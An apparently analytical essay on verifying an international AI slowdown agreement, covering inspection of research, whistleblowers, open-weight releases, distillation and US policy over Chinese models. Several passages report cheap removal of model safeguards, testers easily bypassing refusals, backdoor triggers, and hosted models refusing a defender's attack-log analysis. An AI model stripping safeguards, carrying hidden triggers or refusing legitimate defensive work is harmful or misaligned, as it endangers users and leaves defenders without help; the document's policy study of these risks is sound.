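New START let a country cover its warheads, as long as each had its own cover, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. Inspectors could therefore count the warheads without seeing their design.

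An algorithm is much harder to inspect than a missile. A missile is large, comes from a factory and can carry a tag, and cutting it in half destroys it. A new training method might be a few lines of code or an idea in a researcher's head. Anyone can copy it in a second, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. Inspectors also have to understand a method to recognize that it is new, and they can then take that knowledge home. The INF inspectors went to bases, depots, test ranges and factories. Choussat and Khoja have in mind something closer to reading engineers' notes in the design offices, which the INF inspectors did not do.

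A government can also reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. The United States accused Russia of doing this with its 9M729 missile. According to US intelligence, Russia tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied breaking the treaty, and the dispute lasted from 2014 until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. An AI company could combine two approved experiments into a method that inspectors would not have approved.

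Inspections also depend on relations between the countries involved. Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022, citing the travel restrictions that followed its invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses the treaty's expiry in February 2026, which left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly disrupt an AI agreement and its inspections, and a laboratory can switch to different work much faster than a missile factory can.

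### Finding forbidden research

Scher's paper looks at how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research, and leaves open what the ban should cover. It considers three kinds of violators: a secret government project, a known company that breaks the rules, and academics or other researchers with few resources.

Secret research is detectable mainly because it needs chips and people with rare skills, but it may not need many chips. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The draft treaty allows clusters twice that size outside monitored sites, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find them all. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips.

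A ban would also deter many researchers. Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If 30,000 people do such work today, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000. Even 300 could run a serious project if one government brought them together, since GPT-4 had about that many contributors.

Automation makes secret research harder to detect. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the research, it needs only the chips and a copy of a capable model. But people have fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring human researchers that way. Scher considers undeclared data centers the hardest problem, and they become more dangerous if AI systems can already do the research before an agreement starts.

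The paper lists 28 measures, some of them already used in other industries. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. A company could ask at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no banned research was taking place. Such statements would be cheap to collect but wouldn't stop a determined government.

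For known companies, Scher favors automated code review. An AI system would read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. This is the closest equivalent to a cover over a warhead, because inspectors get an answer without seeing the code. It would be hard to prove that the reviewer saw all the code and that nobody tricked it.

Reviewers could also check every large training run for methods they don't recognize. A secret team might invent a method on eight chips, but if the team then wanted to use it on a big monitored cluster, reviewers would ask where it came from. A government with a large hidden data center could avoid this check.

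Improvements to training data are harder to detect. Scher suggests logging the data and limiting how much of it AI systems may generate, but techniques for verifying which data a model was trained on need more research. This gap could be serious, because Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from model recipes. Scher is uncertain how well governments could verify research restrictions overall.

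### Whistleblowers and interviews

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at exposing secret projects. If each of 300 employees independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 95 percent. If a hand-picked team of 20 had AI systems do most of the research, the chance would be 18 percent or less.

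The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith. Member countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and help them travel safely. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement. A credible report could lead to an inspection of the suspected site.

Scher also suggests paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret military laboratory would not pay a fine, so a whistleblower program for AI would need its own fund. The laboratory's employees would also be revealing classified work, which is a crime in the United States and China, so many would have to leave the country before they could speak.

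Interviews depend less on individual courage, because everyone has to attend. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed list to protect other secrets. Scher suggests that the employee's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But few employees would reveal a secret government project with that government listening.

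Lie detectors would not solve this. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a test catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the innocent. It would flag 16 violators and 998 innocent people. Scher notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal might justify a closer look.

The right to inspect a suspicious site can also go unused. The chemical weapons treaty lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues.

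### Privacy and free inquiry

Whole-lab inspection would let a foreign government read the messages of thousands of employees, including those about health, family and politics. Choussat and Khoja themselves warn that Beijing could bribe or coerce Chinese nationals who work at American laboratories. Access to those employees' messages would give Chinese inspectors more to use against them.

Other measures would affect the general public. One of Scher's proposals is to scan everything people ask AI models, and everything the models answer, for signs of forbidden research. This would provide strong assurance only if it covered almost all the relevant chips. A government with such a system could easily use it to look for political dissent too.

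Restrictions on publishing have some precedent. US law automatically classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the government can block the publication of patent applications that affect national security. Scher proposes that researchers in high-risk fields submit their results for review before publishing. But it is hard to predict what research will lead to, so cautious reviewers would probably hold back a lot of harmless work.

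Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the main dangers of these measures. The risk is high with monitoring software on researchers' computers and very low with a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Reviews could be automated, with a person involved only when something suspicious turns up, and an international judge could approve searches. These safeguards would protect people less in a country where courts rarely overrule the government.

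### Research without a laboratory

Thousands of people also improve AI in public by posting papers, code and datasets. They have no shared office for inspectors to visit and no employer who logs their work. Public research is powerful, since all the recipes and data that Patel and Han tested were public.

Such research is at least easy to find. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 of the nuclear agency's tools and found that its database of public information is among the easiest to adapt. The system searches the web by keyword for news, scientific articles and social media posts, and updates twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then check the results. A version for AI could track papers, model releases, patents and hardware shipments, and independent researchers could build it without government permission.

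Inspectors would learn of a newly published method at the same time as everyone else. Review before publication would prevent this, but it is much easier to impose on a university professor with a grant than on an anonymous volunteer or anyone in a country outside the agreement. Many contributions are also small improvements that look harmless on their own.

Inspectors would have more success where people use the methods. If large clusters could run only approved methods, a published improvement would not automatically speed up the biggest training runs, though it would still help anyone with a small or hidden cluster. Governments could also leave public research alone, estimate its pace with a database like Krawec's, and lower the compute limits to match.

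## What released model weights do to an agreement

When a company publishes the weights of a powerful model, competitors, foreign governments and criminals all get the finished result of a training run that took thousands of chips, and they get it at the same moment. Publishing a new training method gives them less, because they still need chips, data and skill to use it. An agreement to slow development can control much more before the weights are released than afterwards.

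### From publication to the next model

Until a model's weights are published, one known developer holds them, and inspectors can find the cluster that produced them. An agreement could require the developer to test the model, delay publication, or keep the weights private. Developers usually publish weights by uploading them to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and anyone can then make copies that are as good as the original.

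In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the files take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive and could be downloaded in just over six hours at one gigabit per second. A government could order hosting sites to delete the files, which would make the model harder to find, but it could not remove copies on private drives or in countries that ignored the order. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July report from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes this permanent risk of misuse among its central warnings.

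Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs enough chips to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. An agreement that tracked chips would therefore keep some control over who could run released models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits an undeclared cluster to 16 H100s, which also caps its chip memory at 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, so it would not fit entirely on such a cluster's chips. But inspectors at declared sites would be looking for banned training, and running an existing model would be legal.

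Even this control does not cover smaller models. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight release from 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

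Further training can remove a model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke down a model's safety training for less than $0.20, and a 2025 AISI finding that removing safeguards can take just minutes.

The safeguards on newer models have not worked much better. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the testers easily got past these refusals. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on software exploits or cyberattacks, according to The Decoder. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can also weaken safeguards by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose. It describes several methods for making weights resist tampering, all at an early stage.

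An agreement that relies on measuring compute cannot detect this kind of change. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 50,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about 75 seconds. The draft treaty's reporting threshold is more than 300,000 times as high.

Larger changes are easier to control because the draft caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, and this cap covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Sixteen undeclared H100s would need about six months to reach it. The draft would therefore limit how much more capable users could make an existing model, but it would not stop them from making the model less safe.

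Developers can also use released models to train new ones. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. A company that keeps its model closed can limit how many questions each customer asks, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the copier can work unmonitored on private hardware and record the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. DeepSeek released six smaller distilled models alongside its R1 model in January 2025.

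Small-scale distillation would be hard to detect under the draft treaty. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of another model's output takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could do it in 11 days. If the stronger model has 100 billion weights, generating its output would take the same chips about another five weeks, but the draft does not count that as training. A copy large enough to rival frontier models would need a much bigger cluster, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

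### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. The table gives the main measurements from 2025 and 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal cyber tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
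| AISI, simulated network attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | 4 on average |

AISI's short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the longer tests, a model must carry out a whole attack. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders a real attacker would face. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

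The October gap looks larger than most of the July figures, but Epoch AI used a different test, so this doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind. They may have, since two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made an unusually large jump in cyber ability in April, and AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat it. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model that learns from another's answers might pick up its common skills more easily than the rare ones that the hardest attacks require.

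A model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. One long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Open-weight models trail the frontier by more in safety than in capability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

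These measurements all compare only released models. They would not have counted OpenAI's internal prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, so the leading companies are probably further ahead than the table suggests.

### How long a lead lasts in a slowdown

If closed developers stopped and open-weight developers continued at the same speed, the lead would disappear in roughly the length of the gap, which is about four months for general ability. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, open-weight developers would need 8/14 of a year, or about seven months, to catch up. The four-month estimate is presumably shorter because the frontier was rising faster than usual in early 2026.

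A partial slowdown would preserve the lead for longer. If the frontier rose by 7 points a year and open-weight models by 14, the lead would shrink by 7 points a year and last about 14 months.

Open-weight developers might also slow down when the frontier stops, because distillation could help them catch up with a frozen model but would help much less in getting past it. If they improved at only 7 points a year, catching up with a frozen frontier would again take about 14 months. These estimates are rough, but even in the slowest case open-weight developers would catch up in little more than a year, whereas the draft treaty is meant to last for decades.

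After that year, anyone could download the most capable models. This would be less safe than before the slowdown, because nobody could withdraw the models or monitor their use.

An agreement between the United States and China could prevent much of this. Chinese companies made all the open-weight models named in the table, so Beijing could require them to slow down too. A slowdown by American companies alone would leave the Chinese companies free to continue. US chip controls may make it harder for them to train new models but cannot stop them from publishing models they have already trained, as Commey notes.

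### Whom a restriction delays

The usual reason for withholding a model is to delay attackers and give defenders time to prepare. Commey's paper uses a mathematical model to examine whether attackers are the ones delayed.

A laboratory has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defense. It can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Three groups respond to this decision:

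- Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence services and organized criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distill the model or use a foreign one.
- Defenders can look for a substitute too, but many of them are small organizations with less money and fewer options.
- Opportunistic adversaries cause harm only if a capable model is easy to get.

If the laboratory withholds the model, a group's chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and 1/λ is the average number of years it takes to find one. Publishing the weights makes it certain that the group has the model or a substitute, which adds q × e^(−λt) to its expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to the group.

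Commey then adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

W is social welfare, b is the yearly benefit of access, and H is the yearly harm. The discount rate ρ makes later years count for less, and I is a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. The harm consists of opportunistic misuse and a second part that grows with the difference between what sophisticated adversaries and defenders can do.

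The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. In a simplified version of the model, publication becomes better than control once the rate at which adversaries find substitutes passes a threshold. But if opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is large enough, control is better however quickly they find one.

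In a hypothetical one-year example, sophisticated adversaries wait an average of six months for a substitute (λ = 2), defenders wait an average of two years (λ = 0.5), and opportunists never find one. The model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1). The values in the fourth column are invented.

| Group | Chance of a substitute after one year | Added by publication | Value of full access | Effect of publication |
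|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 86% | 0.14 | −10 | −1.4 |
| Defenders | 39% | 0.61 | +10 | +6.1 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | 0% | 1.00 | −3 | −3.0 |
| Irreversible loss | | | | −1.0 |

The total is about +0.7, so publication is slightly better. If opportunists did harm worth 4 instead of 3, the total would be about −0.3 and withholding would be better. Nobody has measured these harms well enough to tell the two cases apart.

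An agreement would also change the waiting times. Much of the argument for publication depends on someone else soon releasing a similar model. If an agreement kept all such models private, adversaries might wait five years on average and defenders ten. Publication would then add 0.82 to the adversaries' capability and 0.90 to the defenders'. With the original values, the total would be about −3.1, which clearly favors withholding. So a company can reasonably support open release today and also support banning it under an agreement that binds everyone.

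Commey's own calculations use a longer period and more detailed assumptions. Sophisticated adversaries wait just over a year on average, and defenders wait about 17 months. The highest-scoring policy, at −1.07, gives defenders the model 1.72 years before publication. Immediate release with safeguards scores −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted release −1.96. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the calculations allow a maximum of two years.

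Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards was best in 44 percent, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimally restricted release in 7 percent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32 percent of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in 8 percent with a narrower range.

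The ranking depends at least as much on the assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, as on how fast the adversaries find substitutes. The model also treats the groups' waiting times as independent, but one foreign release would supply attackers and defenders on the same day.

For an agreement on pacing, the model's most important omission is how publishing weights affects later development. It assumes that the laboratory has already finished its work and that its decision about publishing doesn't change how quickly anyone builds the next AI system. If published weights help competitors catch up, they may also push everyone to race, and the calculation leaves out that effect. This omission probably makes publication look better than it would be under an agreement meant to buy time.

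There is some evidence that defenders can be the ones who wait. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack code. The company completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is one incident, and Commey points out that it does not show how often hosted models refuse defenders' requests.

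### Restriction and graded openness

Gomes argues that restricting access can reduce safety by moving AI use where nobody can see it. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent, so most countries cannot train advanced models themselves. If they also lost access to open weights, some users would turn to smuggled chips, secret use or providers in less regulated countries, and the rest would depend on foreign cloud companies.

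Gomes also doubts that restricting access to weights would stop people from removing safeguards. The experiment that cost less than $0.20 used OpenAI's paid service for customizing its closed models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent it. The proposed alternative is to let weights circulate and build checks into the chips that run them.

Some people evade restrictions, but restrictions can still be useful if most people do not. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, well under 1 percent of the H100s that Nvidia shipped in 2024 alone. Other smugglers surely escaped detection, but the controls seem to have made large purchases difficult. OpenAI can close a customer's account or withdraw its customization service, but it could not cut off access to weights it had published.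 Checks built into new chips would not affect the older hardware that already runs open-weight models.

Özcan and colleagues want how open a model is to depend on how well its developer can show that it is safe. Most models could stay open. A model above a risk threshold would be released only to approved researchers, as some medical databases are now, or kept in a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers can work with a model without getting its weights. The most dangerous models might not be suitable for any form of open access.

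They see a need for common standards because companies now judge similar models very differently. In 2025 Anthropic kept its Opus 4 model closed and warned that the model might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests, and anyone could download it. R1 was not necessarily more dangerous, since general scores are weak evidence of whether a model can help make weapons, but no shared test existed to compare the two models' risks.

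The graded approach is weakest where it lets approved users download the weights. If 200 research groups have a copy and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 87 percent. Legal conditions offer little protection. Meta's license prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Sandboxes rule out some research that needs the weights themselves, but they avoid this problem and are the safer choice for models that would be dangerous if leaked.

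### Rules for release

An agreement could combine several rules for new models. None of them would recall a model that is already public.

| Rule | Effect on models already public | What the draft treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Free release below a threshold | They stay available, even if they are above it | No rule on release |
| Testing before release | Tests could warn defenders what to expect | Tests of new models, to help decide whether to change the thresholds |
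| Delayed release | None | Nothing |
| Access without weights | Users keep their copies | No requirement, but owners may keep their models private |
| Ban on release above a line | Large hosting sites could delete them, but private copies would remain | A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP |

A threshold below which developers could freely release model weights would spare most small developers any paperwork. Training compute is a poor basis for that threshold, because a distilled model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to create. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks, but Gomes points out that smaller models that users can run and alter at home may fall below that level.

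Capability tests are more promising for limits on release than for limits on training, because they can still stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model that already exists. Negotiators could allow the release of any model that adds nothing significant to what people can already download. Unlike a fixed compute limit, this standard would not loosen as training methods improved.

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the larger gpt-oss model about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceed the draft's training cap. A release threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop companies from publishing new models trained with this much compute, but these two would stay online.

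Testing before release has to assume that users will remove the safeguards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training the model to misbehave and then measuring what it could do. The results also have to arrive before the weights are published. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 afterwards, when a bad result could no longer have prevented publication. Even a careful test can miss abilities that better post-training or new tools bring out a year later. A closed model's developer can then add restrictions, but released weights can't be recalled, so the test for an open-weight model would need a wide safety margin.

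A delay helps only if defenders use the time. In Commey's model, the chance that a selected defender deploys protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before publication is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' rate of deployment, λ the adversaries' rate of finding substitutes and τ the length of the delay in years. Suppose that defenders need about five months on average, so μ = 2.5, and adversaries six, so λ = 2. A six-month delay then works about 50 percent of the time. Extending it to a year raises this to only 55 percent, because by then most adversaries have found another model. If an agreement kept similar models private and adversaries waited five years on average, a one-year delay would work 86 percent of the time.

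Most developers have waited much less than that. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3, and DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model. Commey would tie the end of a delay to results, such as tested security fixes and protected systems, which makes more sense than a fixed date. But a developer might then wait a long time for organizations it does not control.

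Access without weights keeps the controls of a closed model, but the provider still decides who may use the model and for what, which was Hugging Face's problem. Commey suggests two remedies for emergencies. Important defenders could keep an approved copy on their own secure machines, or providers could offer them a special mode that refuses less and logs all use. Approved copies could leak, so an agreement would have to limit their number.

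A ban on publishing models above a certain level of capability is the simplest rule to state, and it would work best alongside limits on development. In Commey's calculations, controlled access is the better option when opportunistic misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. An effective agreement would make substitutes slower to find. Without an agreement, a ban in one country would mostly disadvantage its own developers, since users could download a similar model elsewhere.

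None of the draft treaty's 15 articles covers publishing weights. Scher and colleagues mention the subject in a list of preparatory steps and suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and for tests of whether models help people make biological and similar weapons. Their training cap makes a release rule less urgent, because a developer that obeyed it would have only fairly weak models to publish. An agreement with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, or one that only slowed development, would still allow models that are dangerous to release. Its negotiators would have to agree on publication rules before the first such model was ready.

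## Open-weight developers, rival firms and the national security case

Startups and large companies in the United States build products on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. When US officials began discussing restrictions on those models in July 2026, much of the industry objected publicly. A pacing agreement that covered open release would face the same opposition, and would also have to contend with security officials who think the current rules are too loose.

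### From the July letters to the House report

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. The administration claims Moonshot copied from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

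The same day, the Little Tech Association, a new startup group, wrote to Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of almost 200 companies. It asked the administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, which many young companies depend on, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

Larger companies followed on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The launch version has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. OpenAI joined late, so reports differ on whether it signed. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, correctly listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as absent at launch. OpenAI had signed by July 25, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google also signed that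 weekend. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They conceded that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them.

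Anthropic published its position on July 27 in an essay by Amodei. The essay said the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and considers those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei instead called for keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

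On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency widened the government's accusations by naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

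On November 20, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook* after a seven-month investigation. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and starting an American open-weight program (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

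### What is in force

None of this has led to a general ban on Chinese models. Some government departments prohibit them, including those from DeepSeek, but private companies may use them, as Slashdot noted in July. The House chairmen's proposals remain recommendations. In September, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

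Existing restrictions apply to chips and companies. Since November 19, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for Chinese companies to access large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. Zhipu is also on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. Zhipu still publishes weights that anyone can download.

### Dependence on Chinese models

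The House chairmen compare Chinese AI models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think Chinese AI models could be a worse problem, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

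Airbnb is one of their main examples. Its assistant, which uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States, and Alibaba could not switch off its copy. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Airbnb's model would gradually go out of date, and the company could spend some months replacing it.

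The dependence is therefore mainly on future models, and the chairmen have some evidence that access to those could get worse. New Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A slowdown would reduce this problem because existing models would stay competitive for longer.

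Supporters of open weights can also point out that access to American closed models is easier to cut off. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two strongest models in June, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) therefore recommends open-weight models as one form of insurance for countries without frontier developers of their own.

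### Hidden flaws

A Chinese developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then write insecure code or leak data. The House chairmen are right to warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If a model uses 100,000 distinct tokens and the trigger is four tokens long, there are 10²⁰ possible triggers. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years.

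The developers answer that anyone can inspect an open-weight model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the full version of the July letter, compares this to open-source software, where outsiders find and repair flaws. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a programmer can read source code but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. Researchers can still study an open-weight model's internal activity, retrain it and run as many tests as they like, which they cannot do with a closed model.

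Open weights make hidden flaws easier to find, though failing to find one is weak evidence that a model is safe. Companies can also limit the damage a flawed model could do by restricting its access. A model that summarizes support cases does not need passwords or the open internet, whatever country it came from.

### Attackers and defenders

The evidence for the misuse argument is stronger. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits by itself at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen estimate that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute.

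They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in September and October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It is hard to know how much the model contributed. Woodward and Rogoyski find that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

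The chairmen conclude from the Zhipu result that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But their own comparison still implies a gap of about five months, and Epoch AI measured six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. The more important change is that models half a year behind are now more capable, so a lag that was harmless when models could barely write working exploits is much more dangerous.

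Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse either. In the first publicly reported largely autonomous AI espionage campaign, in 2025, attackers used Anthropic's closed coding agent against about 30 organizations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign because it could see how people were using its model, but Moonshot could not detect a similar campaign that ran on a private copy of Kimi K3.

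The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July intrusion supports them. Amodei replies that equal access may still favor the attacker. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so the signatories' argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology.

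Amodei also argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan attacks.

### The American lead

Amodei's greater worry is that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

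According to Amodei, China stays close to the United States in AI because of American chips and distillation. Distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

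The amounts of data suggest that copying played a more limited role. Even 10 billion copied tokens would be 0.1 percent of a training run on 10 trillion tokens, so the companies must still have trained their own base models. Copied answers are more useful in post-training, where a small number of good examples can improve a model considerably. In the Kimi K3 case, Moonshot had little time to collect answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 before mid-July, because the government ordered the model's suspension three days after its June 9 launch. Moonshot could have copied answers from earlier models, though.

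The best evidence that distillation matters comes from attempts to stop it. According to anonymous sources familiar with the matter in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. It instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to Z.AI, matches models three or four times its size. The restrictions seem to have delayed Z.AI, but they also gave it a reason to find more efficient methods.

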